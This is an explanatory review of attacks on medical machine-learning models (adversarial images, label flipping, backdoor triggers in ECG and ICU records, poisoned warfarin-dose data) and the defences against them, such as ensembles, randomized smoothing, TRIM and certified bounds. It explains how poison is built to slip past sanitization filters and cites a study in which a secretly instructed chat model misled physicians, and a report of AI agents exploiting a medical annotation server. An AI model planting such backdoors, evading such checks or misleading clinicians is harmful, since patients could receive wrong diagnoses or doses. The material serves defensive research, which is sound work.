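# Defending medical machine-learning models against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs: multiple classifiers, smoothed decision boundaries and data sanitization

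## How medical models are attacked and what the three kinds of defence try to do

Machine-learning models in medicine read chest X-rays, grade photographs of the retina, classify moles as benign or malignant, and use patient records to estimate the chance of dying in intensive care. These models make mistakes by accident, but an attacker can also cause mistakes, either by changing the scan or record that the model reads or by tampering with the examples it learned from. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and how to withstand them. Medical research uses three kinds of defence: combining several classifiers, smoothing the boundaries between diagnoses, and cleaning the training data.

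### How a classifier reaches a diagnosis

Developers build most medical models by supervised learning. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) explains the method for radiology. During training, an algorithm reads a set of images with their labels ("pneumothorax", "no finding") and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. During inference, the finished model reads a new image and returns a score. Somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a score counts as positive. This choice is more clinical than technical, because calling a diseased scan normal and calling a normal scan diseased differ in how much harm they do.

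Each image corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The cutoff splits this space into a positive and a negative region, which meet at a surface called the decision boundary. Training determines the boundary fairly well where there are many examples. Elsewhere, its position depends largely on chance details of the fitting, and it may pass very close to ordinary scans, in directions in which real patients' scans never differ.

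### Many small changes to one scan

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write it as x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the change. The model must misclassify x + δ, and the distance between x and x + δ must not exceed a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. The budget limits the change to any single pixel when distance is measured with the L-infinity norm, and the square root of the summed squares of all the changes when it is measured with the L2 norm. Security researchers call attacks with such inputs evasion.

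One explanation for why a tiny δ is enough is that neural networks behave largely linearly. Dong and colleagues trace this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues. In a made-up example, a model computes a risk score from an image of 10,000 pixels, each with brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the image as diseased if the total is above zero. A healthy patient's image scores −1, which is a 27% probability of disease on the usual logistic scale.

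Now the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, but all 10,000 together add 2. This raises the score to +1 and the probability to 73%. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. In general, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it grows with the number of pixels while the change to each one stays invisible.

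Close to any given image, a deep neural network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the network's error with respect to each pixel. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error, trims any change that exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats. This requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access, who sees only the outputs, can estimate the direction by testing different inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, hoping for transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

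### Tampering with what the model learns from

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves. The crudest version flips labels at random. In the survey *SoK*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this on models that predict death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a patient's record. Flipping one label in ten cut a decision tree's accuracy from 86.5% to 77.6%, while five other kinds of model lost at most slightly more than two percentage points. Ordinary performance checks also tend to catch attacks that degrade a model's overall performance.

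A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker puts a chosen pattern, the trigger, into some training examples and gives them all the label he wants. The model then behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. Chang and colleagues built a backdoor for a heart-rhythm classifier trained on single-lead electrocardiograms, using a short cosine wave as the trigger and atrial fibrillation as the false diagnosis. The wave covered 2% of each poisoned recording. When 5% of the training recordings were poisoned, the model gave the false diagnosis on 97.67% of triggered inputs (the attack success rate). Its clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on untouched recordings, fell from 85.08% to 83.05%, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would have seen only a two-point drop. With 1% of the recordings poisoned, the same trigger had no effect. That result does not establish a safe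 threshold, because a backdoor in a logistic regression on the intensive-care records worked 94.05% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned.

Some attackers cannot choose the labels, because a radiologist or laboratory assigns them afterwards. They can still alter the images and leave the labels correct. These clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples, but the examples look right to anyone who reviews them.

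### Who could reach the model, and where

An attacker can interfere at several points on an image's route through a hospital. A scanner writes the image to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Annotators take images from this archive and add labels or outlines. A developer trains a model on the annotated images and ships it as a file. The hospital loads the file, runs the model on new images and text, and passes the output to a doctor or a billing system. An attacker who alters stored images can poison a future model if the images are used for training, or deceive the current model if they are used as inputs. An attacker can also replace the model file, without poisoning training data or altering inputs. In federated learning, where several hospitals train a joint model by exchanging parameter updates instead of patient data, a compromised member can send in poisoned updates.

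Chang and colleagues sort the possible attackers by identity, motive and access.

| Attacker | Possible motive | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Hiding a stigmatised condition; moving up a surgical waiting list | Data they supply themselves, for example in telemedicine |
| Doctors, nurses and other staff | Billing for needless treatment; insurance fraud | Usually black-box, with control over what goes into the model |
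| Companies that host the model | Mainly curiosity about confidential data | Anything from the training data to the parameters |
| Insurers and other outside organisations | Income that depends on the model's output | Little of their own; likely to work with another party |
| Criminals | Ransom, disruption, stolen records | None at first; they break in through image archives and outdated operating systems |

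Staff deserve the most concern because they have a motive and can alter the input. Medical fraud is already common without machine learning. Chang and colleagues cite a US Department of Justice case against 193 defendants, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, with $1.6 billion in actual losses. White-box access is rare outside the company that runs the model, but researchers assume attackers have it when they test a defence because it shows the worst case.

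Research covers these areas unevenly. Chang and colleagues collected 101 papers from security and AI venues over ten years. Of the surveyed studies, 43.8% dealt with evasion, 41.1% with diagnosis from images, and 2% with disease risk prediction. They found no published attacks on surgical guidance or surgical robots. Nearly all the experiments used public datasets in controlled settings, because hospital data are private and attacking a working clinic would be unethical. So the evidence on defences is most plentiful for adversarial images and rather sparse for records.

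### The demonstration that brought the problem to medicine

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argued that adversarial attacks are a particular concern in medicine. They trained three classifiers on public images to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. All three started from ResNet-50, a widely used network. The team attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by at most 0.02. They also made adversarial patches, which are conspicuous but optimised to work on any image. For comparison, they pasted in patches cut from real images that the model had classified with high confidence. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

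| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, transferred from another model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred from another model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

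The figures after the attack show robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under a stated attack. In the white-box row, every answer was wrong, and the models' average confidence was 100%. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores above a randomly chosen healthy one, fell from 0.86–0.94 to zero. Guessing would give 0.5.

Finlayson and colleagues call their transferred attacks black-box, but they made them on a second model with the same architecture as the victim. Under the definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, these attacks are gray-box, because the attacker knows more than the model's outputs but not everything about it. An attacker who knew only the outputs might do worse. But Finlayson and colleagues observe that nearly all the successful medical image models of the time came from a handful of pretrained networks, so such an attacker had a fair chance of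 guessing the architecture.

Their other arguments concern medicine itself. Specialists often disagree about the true diagnosis, so a reviewer has little basis for objecting when an attacker picks borderline cases. Scans are taken in standard positions and exposures, so attackers avoid the changing light and angles that hamper attacks on self-driving cars. Hospital software is also slow to change. In 2013 most hospitals still used a disease-coding scheme published in 1978. Finally, a cheat who submits another patient's scan risks detection, because retinas and X-rays identify people almost as fingerprints do, but a scan with an adversarial change can still be identified as the patient's own.

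Finlayson and colleagues proposed that scanners store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, when they capture an image, so that anyone could later check whether the file had changed. This takes few resources and would stop most tampering after capture. They admit it would do nothing against a patch stuck on the camera lens. They present their examples of fraud (a dermatologist who gets an insurer's model to approve needless surgery, a drug company that slightly alters tumour measurements in a trial) as hypothetical.

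*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) showed the same weakness on the same three types of image. It also cites a parallel 2018 study by Paschali and colleagues, so Finlayson's group was not the only one working on the problem. Finlayson's group added the argument about money and motive.

### Has it happened?

Vassilev and colleagues list the attacks on machine-learning systems that took place outside research, and none involved a clinical model. Their evasion cases include people who used masks, deepfakes and wigs to get past face recognition and claim unemployment benefits. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among inputs that had confused a commercial phishing detector. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. The poisoning cases are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter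 and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from data that strangers sent them. A medical model that a developer trains once, on data from known hospitals, is a harder target than one that retrains itself on incoming cases, as Gmail's filter did.

The nearest thing to a medical incident dates from autumn 2026. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 10 September Amazon's security team found an exposed server holding records of a campaign against universities in East Asia. The operator had given AI agents a list of addresses and told them to take control of the machines. One of the machines ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for annotating medical images. *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (IANS, 2026) reports that the agents took about 11 minutes to go from mapping the tool's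 interface to writing files of their choice on the server, through a previously unknown flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since listed the flaw, and the US government has told its agencies to patch it, according to *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026). This was a break-in rather than a poisoning, since the operator asked only for control of the server. However, an intruder who can write files on an annotation server is well placed to change labels, and poisoning research has always had to assume that an attacker could reach this step of the data path.

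The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a person looking at a well-made adversarial example cannot see that it has been altered. Chang and colleagues also note that the CONSORT-AI and TRIPOD guidelines for reporting studies of medical AI do not call for any security analysis.

The doctor who reads a model's output may not be a reliable safeguard. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians decided cases from neurocritical care, their own field, using a chat model that the researchers had secretly instructed either to help or to mislead. Harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and experience gave no clear protection. A chat model's arguments are far more persuasive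 than a number beside an X-ray, so the 49% does not carry over to image classifiers, although the failure to notice may well do so.

### Three families of defence

An ensemble consists of several models whose outputs the hospital averages or puts to a vote. A change tuned to fool one model may not fool the others, so an attacker using adversarial examples would have to fool a majority at once. This defence depends on the models making different mistakes, and it weakens when adversarial examples transfer, meaning that those made for one model also fool others. In Finlayson's experiment, transfer was strong for retinal images and weaker for skin images, and an ensemble for lung nodules has since failed as a defence. Ensembles can also reduce the effect of poisoning. If each model trains on a separate part of the data, a few tampered records can corrupt only a few votes.

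Smoothing reshapes the decision boundary so that small changes to a scan no longer cross it. Adversarial training does this while the model learns: the developer repeatedly attacks the model and adds the resulting adversarial examples to the training set with their correct labels. Randomized smoothing leaves training mostly alone and changes how the model answers. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, or abstains and passes the case to a person when the vote is too close. Both methods address adversarial examples, and both usually reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Randomized smoothing does so because adversarial examples still fool the model when the noise is weak, so the noise has to be strong, and strong noise can hide a medical finding that occupies only a few pixels.

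Data sanitization finds suspect training examples and removes or corrects them before or during training. It defends against poisoning and backdoors, but not against adversarial examples aimed at a model trained on clean data. An early method, Region of Non-Interest, adds each example on a trial basis and rejects it if the model's accuracy drops. Later methods look for outliers, or group the training images by the activity they produce inside the network and check for an unusual cluster. Vassilev and colleagues report that such filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and worse against stealthy poisoning. In medicine, cases of a rare disease are also outliers, so a strict filter may delete examples the model already has too few of.

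The three kinds of defence overlap in practice. Some sanitization methods use the votes of an ensemble to pick out examples that appear to be wrong, and some researchers have added noise during training to protect against flipped labels.

### Why old attacks make poor tests

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Defences in this field have often done well against existing attacks and then failed against adaptive ones. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each.

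The risk score from earlier shows how a worthless defence can pass a test. Suppose the hospital rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel now almost never alters the score, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to move in. The rounded model would look almost perfectly robust if tested with that attack. An attacker who knows about the rounding calculates the gradient as if there were no rounding and makes the same changes of 0.02 as before. If brightness values are evenly spread, about one pixel in five is close enough to a rounding edge to jump by a full 0.1. The score moves by 10,000 × 1/5 × 0.1 × 0.01, which is 2 again, and the diagnosis flips as it did without the defence. Researchers call hiding the gradient in this way "gradient masking", and many of the broken defences relied on some form of it.

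Each family of defences calls for its own adaptive attack. Against an ensemble, the attacker follows the gradient of the members' combined output instead of one member's. Against noisy voting, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies. Against sanitization, the attacker constrains the poison to pass the filter, a method that already defeats the filters federated-learning servers use to reject malicious updates. Randomized smoothing has the advantage of a proof that no change smaller than the certified radius can alter the answer. The proof holds even against attacks not yet invented, but it does not cover larger changes or rule out a backdoor already in the trained model.

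## Cleaning poisoned patient records and drug-dose data

Hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each patient and columns for age, test results, genotype or dose. Models trained on these tables are often simple enough that a person can work out by hand how one false row changes them. A developer who suspects poisoning can look for rows that make the model less accurate or that look out of place, but attackers have found ways around both checks.

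### Watching the accuracy

*Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack procedure that worked against six learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets. The procedure generates artificial patient records and adds them to the training set. The attacker can use these records to make the model give a particular diagnosis too often, or just to make it wrong more often. Summary statistics about the training data are enough to carry out the attack, and it still has some effect, though a weaker one, when the attacker has no access at all.

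Their countermeasure is to track several measures of accuracy and investigate when any of them deviates. A hospital that retrains a model every month, for example, could test each version on the same patients and examine the newest batch of records if a measure drops. It needs more than one measure because targeted poisoning can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. If 5% of patients have a disease and the model starts to miss half the cases it used to find, overall accuracy falls by at most 2.5 percentage points, while sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, falls by half.

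Tracking can signal a problem but doesn't identify the bad records. Reject on negative impact (RONI), described earlier as Region of Non-Interest, tries to find them by checking how each record affects the model's performance on a separate validation set. That set has to be trustworthy, because poisoned records in it would distort the comparison. RONI had some success with spam filters, where an attacker could do visible damage with a single email containing every word in the dictionary.

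RONI works badly when the harm is spread across many records. Suppose 100 poisoned records together lower a diagnostic model's accuracy by 10 points, or a tenth of a point each. On a validation set of 50 patients, accuracy can only change in steps of 2 points, so nearly every poisoned record would pass. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) tested RONI on poisoned house-price data with a validation set of the same size. The resulting model's error was 18% higher than that of a model with no defence.

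### Warfarin doses and the TRIM algorithm

Jagielski and colleagues also studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much causes bleeding, too little lets clots form, and the right dose varies widely between patients. With their models trained on clean data, the recommended dose was under 15.5 mg a week for a tenth of patients and over 52.5 mg for another tenth.

The models used linear regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient (including variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9) by a weight and adds the results. Training picks the weights that minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and recorded doses. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate influence, so a few absurd records can pull every prediction towards them.

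The attack added fake patients and repeatedly adjusted their characteristics and doses in whatever direction most increased the model's error. When a fifth of the training records were fake, the doses recommended by LASSO, a common form of regression, changed by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. With 8% fake records, doses still changed by at least 75% for half the patients. The attacker did not need the hospital's own records, because fake patients designed using a substitute dataset did slightly more damage than those designed using the real one.

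Statisticians have long had methods for data with outliers. Huber regression reduces the influence of large errors, and RANSAC fits models to random samples until it finds one that agrees with most of the data. Neither protected the models reliably, because the fake patients resembled real ones. So Jagielski and colleagues designed TRIM, which works as follows on a table of N records:

1. Guess the number of poisoned records, p, and pick N − p records at random.
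2. Fit the model to these records.
3. Use the model to predict the dose for all N records, and compute each record's residual, the gap between its predicted and recorded dose.
4. Keep the N − p records with the smallest residuals.
5. Refit the model to them and return to step 3. Stop when the error on the kept records no longer falls.

A record left out in one round can return in the next. Formally, TRIM looks for the weights w and the set of records S that minimise

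(1/n) × Σ (prediction for record i − dose of record i)² + λΩ(w),

where the sum runs over the records in S, S must contain exactly n = N − p records, and λΩ(w) is an optional penalty on large weights. Trying every possible S would take far too long, so TRIM alternates between improving w and improving S. Neither step can increase the error, and there are only finitely many sets, so it always stops.

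In a made-up example, a model predicts the weekly dose by multiplying a patient's body-size score by a single weight. Four real patients have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and take 10, 20, 30 and 40 mg, so the correct weight is 10. An attacker adds a fake fifth record with a score of 4 and a dose of 5 mg. Ordinary regression on all five records gives a weight of 6.96, so a real patient with a score of 4 would get 28 mg instead of 40.

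Suppose TRIM is run on the assumption that one record is bad, and its first fit happens to leave out the second patient. That fit gives a weight of 6.67.

| Record | Score | Recorded dose | Residual after first fit | Residual after second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 10 mg | 3.3 | 0 |
| Patient 2 | 2 | 20 mg | 6.7 | 0 |
| Patient 3 | 3 | 30 mg | 10.0 | 0 |
| Patient 4 | 4 | 40 mg | 13.3 | 0 |
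| Fake patient | 4 | 5 mg | 21.7 | 35 |

The fake patient has the largest residual, so TRIM drops it, brings back patient 2 and recovers the correct weight of 10. If TRIM starts without patient 4, however, the first fit gives a weight of 5.33. Patient 4 then has the largest residual (18.7, against 16.3 for the fake patient), so TRIM stops with the fake patient still in the data. The mean squared error on the kept records is 143 in this case, compared with 0 for the correct fit, so a developer could avoid the mistake by running TRIM from several random starts and choosing the fit with the lowest error.

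TRIM's guarantee applies to the best possible solution, but not to every solution at which the algorithm might stop. Let α be the number of poisoned records divided by the number of real ones, and suppose the developer guessed p correctly. TRIM could keep exactly the real records, so the best solution's error on the n records it keeps is no higher than the clean model's. At most αn of those records can be poisoned, which leaves at least (1 − α)n real ones. Their average squared error is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's error, or 1.25 times when α is 0.2. TRIM did much better in the experiments, where its error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's on all three datasets (warfarin, loans and house prices). Cleaning the warfarin data took 0.02 seconds.

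### Guessing how much of the data is poisoned

Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the true number of poisoned records, which a hospital would not know. They also reported TRIM's effect only on error, not on doses. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) dealt with both problems.

They also used a more realistic amount of poisoned data. The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the records on average, so the researchers made 2% of the data fake, about as much as one dishonest contributor could supply. Their attack copies the records of patients whose doses are near one end of the allowed range and moves the doses to the other end. The attacker needs a similar dataset but no knowledge of the model. The researchers counted a predicted dose as acceptable if it was within 20% of the patient's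 true dose.

Their defence, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of guesses, such as 0%, 2% and 4%. Each increase in the guess sharply reduces the error on the kept records while poison remains in the data. Once the poison is gone, the error levels off, and iTrim picks the guess at which this happens. The table gives the average error in mg a week, and the change in the number of patients with an acceptable dose compared with the clean model.

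| Model | Error, clean | Error, poisoned | Error, poisoned then cleaned | Acceptable doses, poisoned | Acceptable doses, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | −22.3% | 0.0% |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 | −22.3% | −1.1% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | +1.1% | +0.8% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | −11.4% | +2.8% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 | −14.1% | −2.9% |

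Cleaning undid nearly all the damage. Huber regression needed no cleaning here, although it had failed against the fake patients of Jagielski and colleagues. The results probably differ because the attacks do. Moving doses from one end of the range to the other produces very large errors, which Huber regression is designed to discount. Those errors also make the levelling-off easy for iTrim to spot.

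Both groups tested their filters against attacks that were not designed to evade them. An attacker who knew about iTrim could choose less extreme doses, so that the error would decline gradually without clearly levelling off. Each poisoned record would then do less damage, but neither study measured how much.

### A limit on the damage

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for an upper limit on what any attack could achieve against a given dataset and filter, because testing more attacks cannot establish one. They considered two-class classifiers and filters that delete records too far from the average record of their class. The sphere filter measures distance in all directions, while the slab filter measures it only along the line joining the two class averages, the direction that separates the classes.

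Suppose an attacker adds ε poisoned records for every real one and knows both the real data and the filter. Call the penalty for a wrong prediction the loss. For any model θ, the attack can push the loss on the real data no higher than

U(θ) is the average loss of θ on the real data plus ε times the largest loss θ has on any record that would pass the filter.

This works because training picks the model with the lowest total loss on real and poisoned records together, so that total cannot exceed the total for θ. The θ that makes U smallest gives the tightest limit. A filter lowers the limit by reducing the highest loss a poisoned record can have and still pass. If a model has an average loss of 0.05 on real patients, ε is 0.03, and the worst record that can pass has a loss of 2, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. With a looser filter that admits a record with a loss of 20, the limit is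 0.65.

The limit is approximate. It holds only if performance on the training data carries over to new cases and deleting real outliers hardly changes the model. It also applies only to simple models with a convex loss, which excludes deep neural networks.

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed a perfect filter that knew the true class averages. On two image tasks (telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and dogs from fish), no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned images for every 100 real ones. On film reviews, 3 poisoned reviews per 100 real ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attributed this to the very large number of words unrelated to whether a review is favourable, which give an attacker many ways to hide poisoned data. A table with a few dozen clinical columns should give an attacker fewer, although the warfarin data expand to 167 columns once each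 category has its own column.

### When the poison trains the filter

A real hospital has to estimate the true averages from data that may be poisoned. Suppose 100 real patients take an average of 30 mg of a drug a week, and a filter deletes anyone more than 20 mg from the average. With the true average, the filter would keep doses from 10 to 50 mg. If an attacker adds 30 fake patients who take 56 mg, the average rises to 36 mg and the filter keeps doses from 16 to 56 mg. It then keeps every fake patient and deletes real patients who need less than 16 mg. A small amount of poison barely moves this filter. With only 3 fake patients, the attacker could give them at most 50.6 mg each without the filter deleting them.

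The effect is much larger when there are many columns, because poison can also tilt the line between the two class averages and so rotate the slab filter. When Steinhardt and colleagues let the filter estimate its averages from the poisoned images, 30 poisoned images per 100 real ones raised the error on handwritten digits to 40%. With a perfect filter, the error was guaranteed not to exceed 7%. With 5 or fewer poisoned images per 100 real ones, the digits and the dog and fish images were still safe. A hospital could come closer to the perfect filter by computing the averages from a smaller set of records that staff have checked against the original charts.

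A year later, the same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an attacker could get past filters with much less poisoned data. They designed attacks to pass five common filters, each of which deleted the most suspicious 5% of every class.

| The filter deletes records that are | How poison passes |
|---|---|
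| Far from their class average | The attacker places it just inside the limit |
| Far from their class average along the line between the classes | The attacker places it just inside the limit |
| Far from their nearest neighbours | Poisoned records are each other's neighbours |
| Badly predicted by a model trained on all the data | A cluster of similar records is worth fitting, so the model learns to predict them |
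| Outside the main patterns of variation in the data | A large enough cluster becomes one of the main patterns |

Clustering the poisoned records does little to weaken an attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier and a filter with fixed limits, an attacker can achieve as much with copies of two poisoned records, one in each class, as with many different ones. Deleting duplicates would not help much, since the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. With 3% poison, their attacks raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of the film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks they tried got past the same sanitization filters.

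These were emails and reviews, and the attacker knew the real training data and the test cases. But the way the poison passes is still relevant to TRIM, which also selects records by how well the model predicts them. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) extends the criticism to filters based on activity inside a neural network, because they also depend on poison being far from clean data.

### Backdoors made of ordinary readings and ordinary gaps

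Unlike the poisoning attacks above, which make a model less accurate overall, a backdoor does harm only when its trigger appears. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in models that predict death in intensive care. They used the records of 21,139 patients from the public database MIMIC-III. Each record has 17 variables, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, in 48 hourly columns.

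Random noise would make a poor trigger here because it would make a patient's recorded height change from hour to hour. So Joe and colleagues measured how each variable's hourly values normally vary together, and drew a random pattern that varied in the same way. The pattern for height is almost flat, while the one for blood pressure can rise and fall. They added these patterns to the records of some patients who had survived, changed the label to death, and left empty cells empty. With 5% of the training records poisoned and the strongest trigger, at least 97% of triggered survivors were predicted to die. The AUROC on clean records stayed about the same.

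They measured the trigger's size by Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to the variable's normal variation, and set it at 2 for each variable. If a variable's 48 readings followed a bell curve, a real patient would typically be about 6.9 from the average on this scale, give or take 0.7. Adding the trigger would move a typical patient to about 7.2, well within the normal range, so a filter that checks one variable at a time would not flag the change.

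The same calculation for all 17 variables together gives a rise from 28.6 to 29.7, more than the spread of 0.7. A filter that examined the whole record might catch some of the poison, though real intensive-care patients vary more than a bell curve predicts, and more than half the cells are empty. To judge how well the trigger was hidden, Joe and colleagues looked at its size and at pictures of the records. They did not run an outlier filter.

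Joe, Park and colleagues next used a particular pattern of missing values as the trigger, in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (2022). Nurses and doctors cannot record everything in an emergency, and about 57% of the cells in these records are empty. Before training, developers usually fill a gap with the last recorded value or a standard one. Many also give the model a mask, a second table that marks which values staff measured and which the software filled in. To plant the trigger, the attacker deletes some measurements and fills other cells by the same rules the hospital's software uses.

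Checking the values would reveal little, since every number in the record is either a real measurement or one the software would have produced itself. The pattern of missing values also looks ordinary. The researchers trained a neural network on real patterns, called masks, to generate new ones. When they paired real masks with generated ones, 45% of the pairs were more alike than the median pair of real masks, compared with the 50% expected from perfect imitation.

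This trigger also needed fewer poisoned records. Against the simplest of four models, it worked 98% of the time with 0.4% of the training records poisoned, while the 2021 trigger needed 3% for the same result. The researchers could limit its effect to one group, such as patients who weighed over 80 kg, by adding the trigger to some lighter patients' records and leaving their labels correct.

Tracking accuracy would catch only an attacker who poisons too many records. Performance on clean data hardly changed with 2% of the records poisoned, but it dropped when the researchers poisoned 5% to make dying patients look like survivors. Deaths made up only 13.5% of the training data, so the researchers had relabelled more than a third of the deaths. TRIM, which discards badly predicted records, is unlikely to help either, because a model that has learned the backdoor predicts the poisoned labels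 very well.

Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the gap trigger is hard to use against a model that does not receive the mask as input. A developer can leave the mask out but will lose some accuracy, because a doctor's decision to order a test often provides information about the patient. Leaving it out would not stop the 2021 trigger, which changes the measurements themselves.

### Rare patients look like poison

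In the warfarin example, TRIM deleted the record of a patient with a body-size score of 4 and a dose of 5 mg. A real patient could have the same record. Some people inherit forms of the CYP2C9 gene that make them break warfarin down slowly, so they need far less than others of the same size. TRIM would delete their records too, and the model would then recommend 40 mg to the next such patient, eight times the right dose.

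The theory does not protect patients whose records are real but unusual. TRIM's guarantee covers only the real records it keeps. Steinhardt and colleagues derive their limit by assuming that real outliers have little effect on the model. That is reasonable for handwritten digits, but not for a hospital whose few slow metabolisers are the only evidence of what dose such people need. If 50 patients in a table of 10,000 have a rare condition, a filter that deletes the most unusual 5% removes 500 records, and all 50 could be among them.

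Average results can hide the loss. If 1% of patients have a rare genotype and their squared error doubles, the average over all patients rises by about 1%, and TRIM matched the clean models to within that same margin. Müller and colleagues found that overestimating the share of poisoned records makes TRIM remove real records and raises the error on new ones, but that error is also an average. A hospital would need to compare errors before and after cleaning separately for each genotype and for the patients on the highest and lowest doses.

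A pharmacist can also review the records a filter flags before anyone deletes them. If the filter flagged 2% of the 5,700 patients in the warfarin data, the pharmacist would have about 114 records to review. A real patient on 5 mg a week has blood tests and prescriptions that explain the dose, while an invented one has no history outside the table. This check covers only the records a filter flags, so it would not find a backdoor made of ordinary readings.

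## Several classifiers voting on lung nodules

Clean training data do not protect a model from an attacker who alters a scan after training. A hospital could guard against this by running each scan through several models and combining their outputs. Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, tried this with lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that are usually harmless but can be early cancers.

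### The defence and its first results

The team trained three convolutional neural networks, the usual type of neural network for analyzing images, to label nodules malignant or benign. The cases came from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US study of CT screening for lung cancer. On unaltered scans, the networks were right 75.1%, 75.5% and 76% of the time.

They then attacked the networks in two ways. In a single step, the fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the network's error. The one-pixel attack changes only one pixel. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* classes the fast gradient sign method as white-box and the one-pixel attack as black-box. The fast gradient sign method cut the three accuracies to 46.4%, 39.24% and 39.71%, while the one-pixel attack lowered each by three percentage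 points or less.

Paul and colleagues combined an ensemble with adversarial training. They trained several networks from different random starting values and included attacked images in the training set. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on medical imaging understanding systems*, a 2023 patent by Paul, Goldgof and colleagues, describes the final step, in which the system combines the networks' probabilities into one and uses it to assign the label. The defended ensemble correctly classified 82.27% of scans under the fast gradient sign method and 81.43% under the one-pixel attack.

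Both figures are higher than any single network achieved on untouched scans, which is strange for a model under attack. Averaging and the extra training images may have made the model better. But the fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute its changes, so the pattern of changes contains information about that label. A network trained on many such images can learn to infer the label from the pattern, as researchers have seen with ordinary photographs. If that happened here, accuracy under this attack would be weak evidence of accuracy under others.

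### When a vote helps

Suppose an attack fools each of three models 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, exactly two fail with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%, and all three fail with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%. The majority is therefore wrong in 21.6% of cases. Using five such models would reduce this to 16.3%, and using 25 would reduce it to below 2%.

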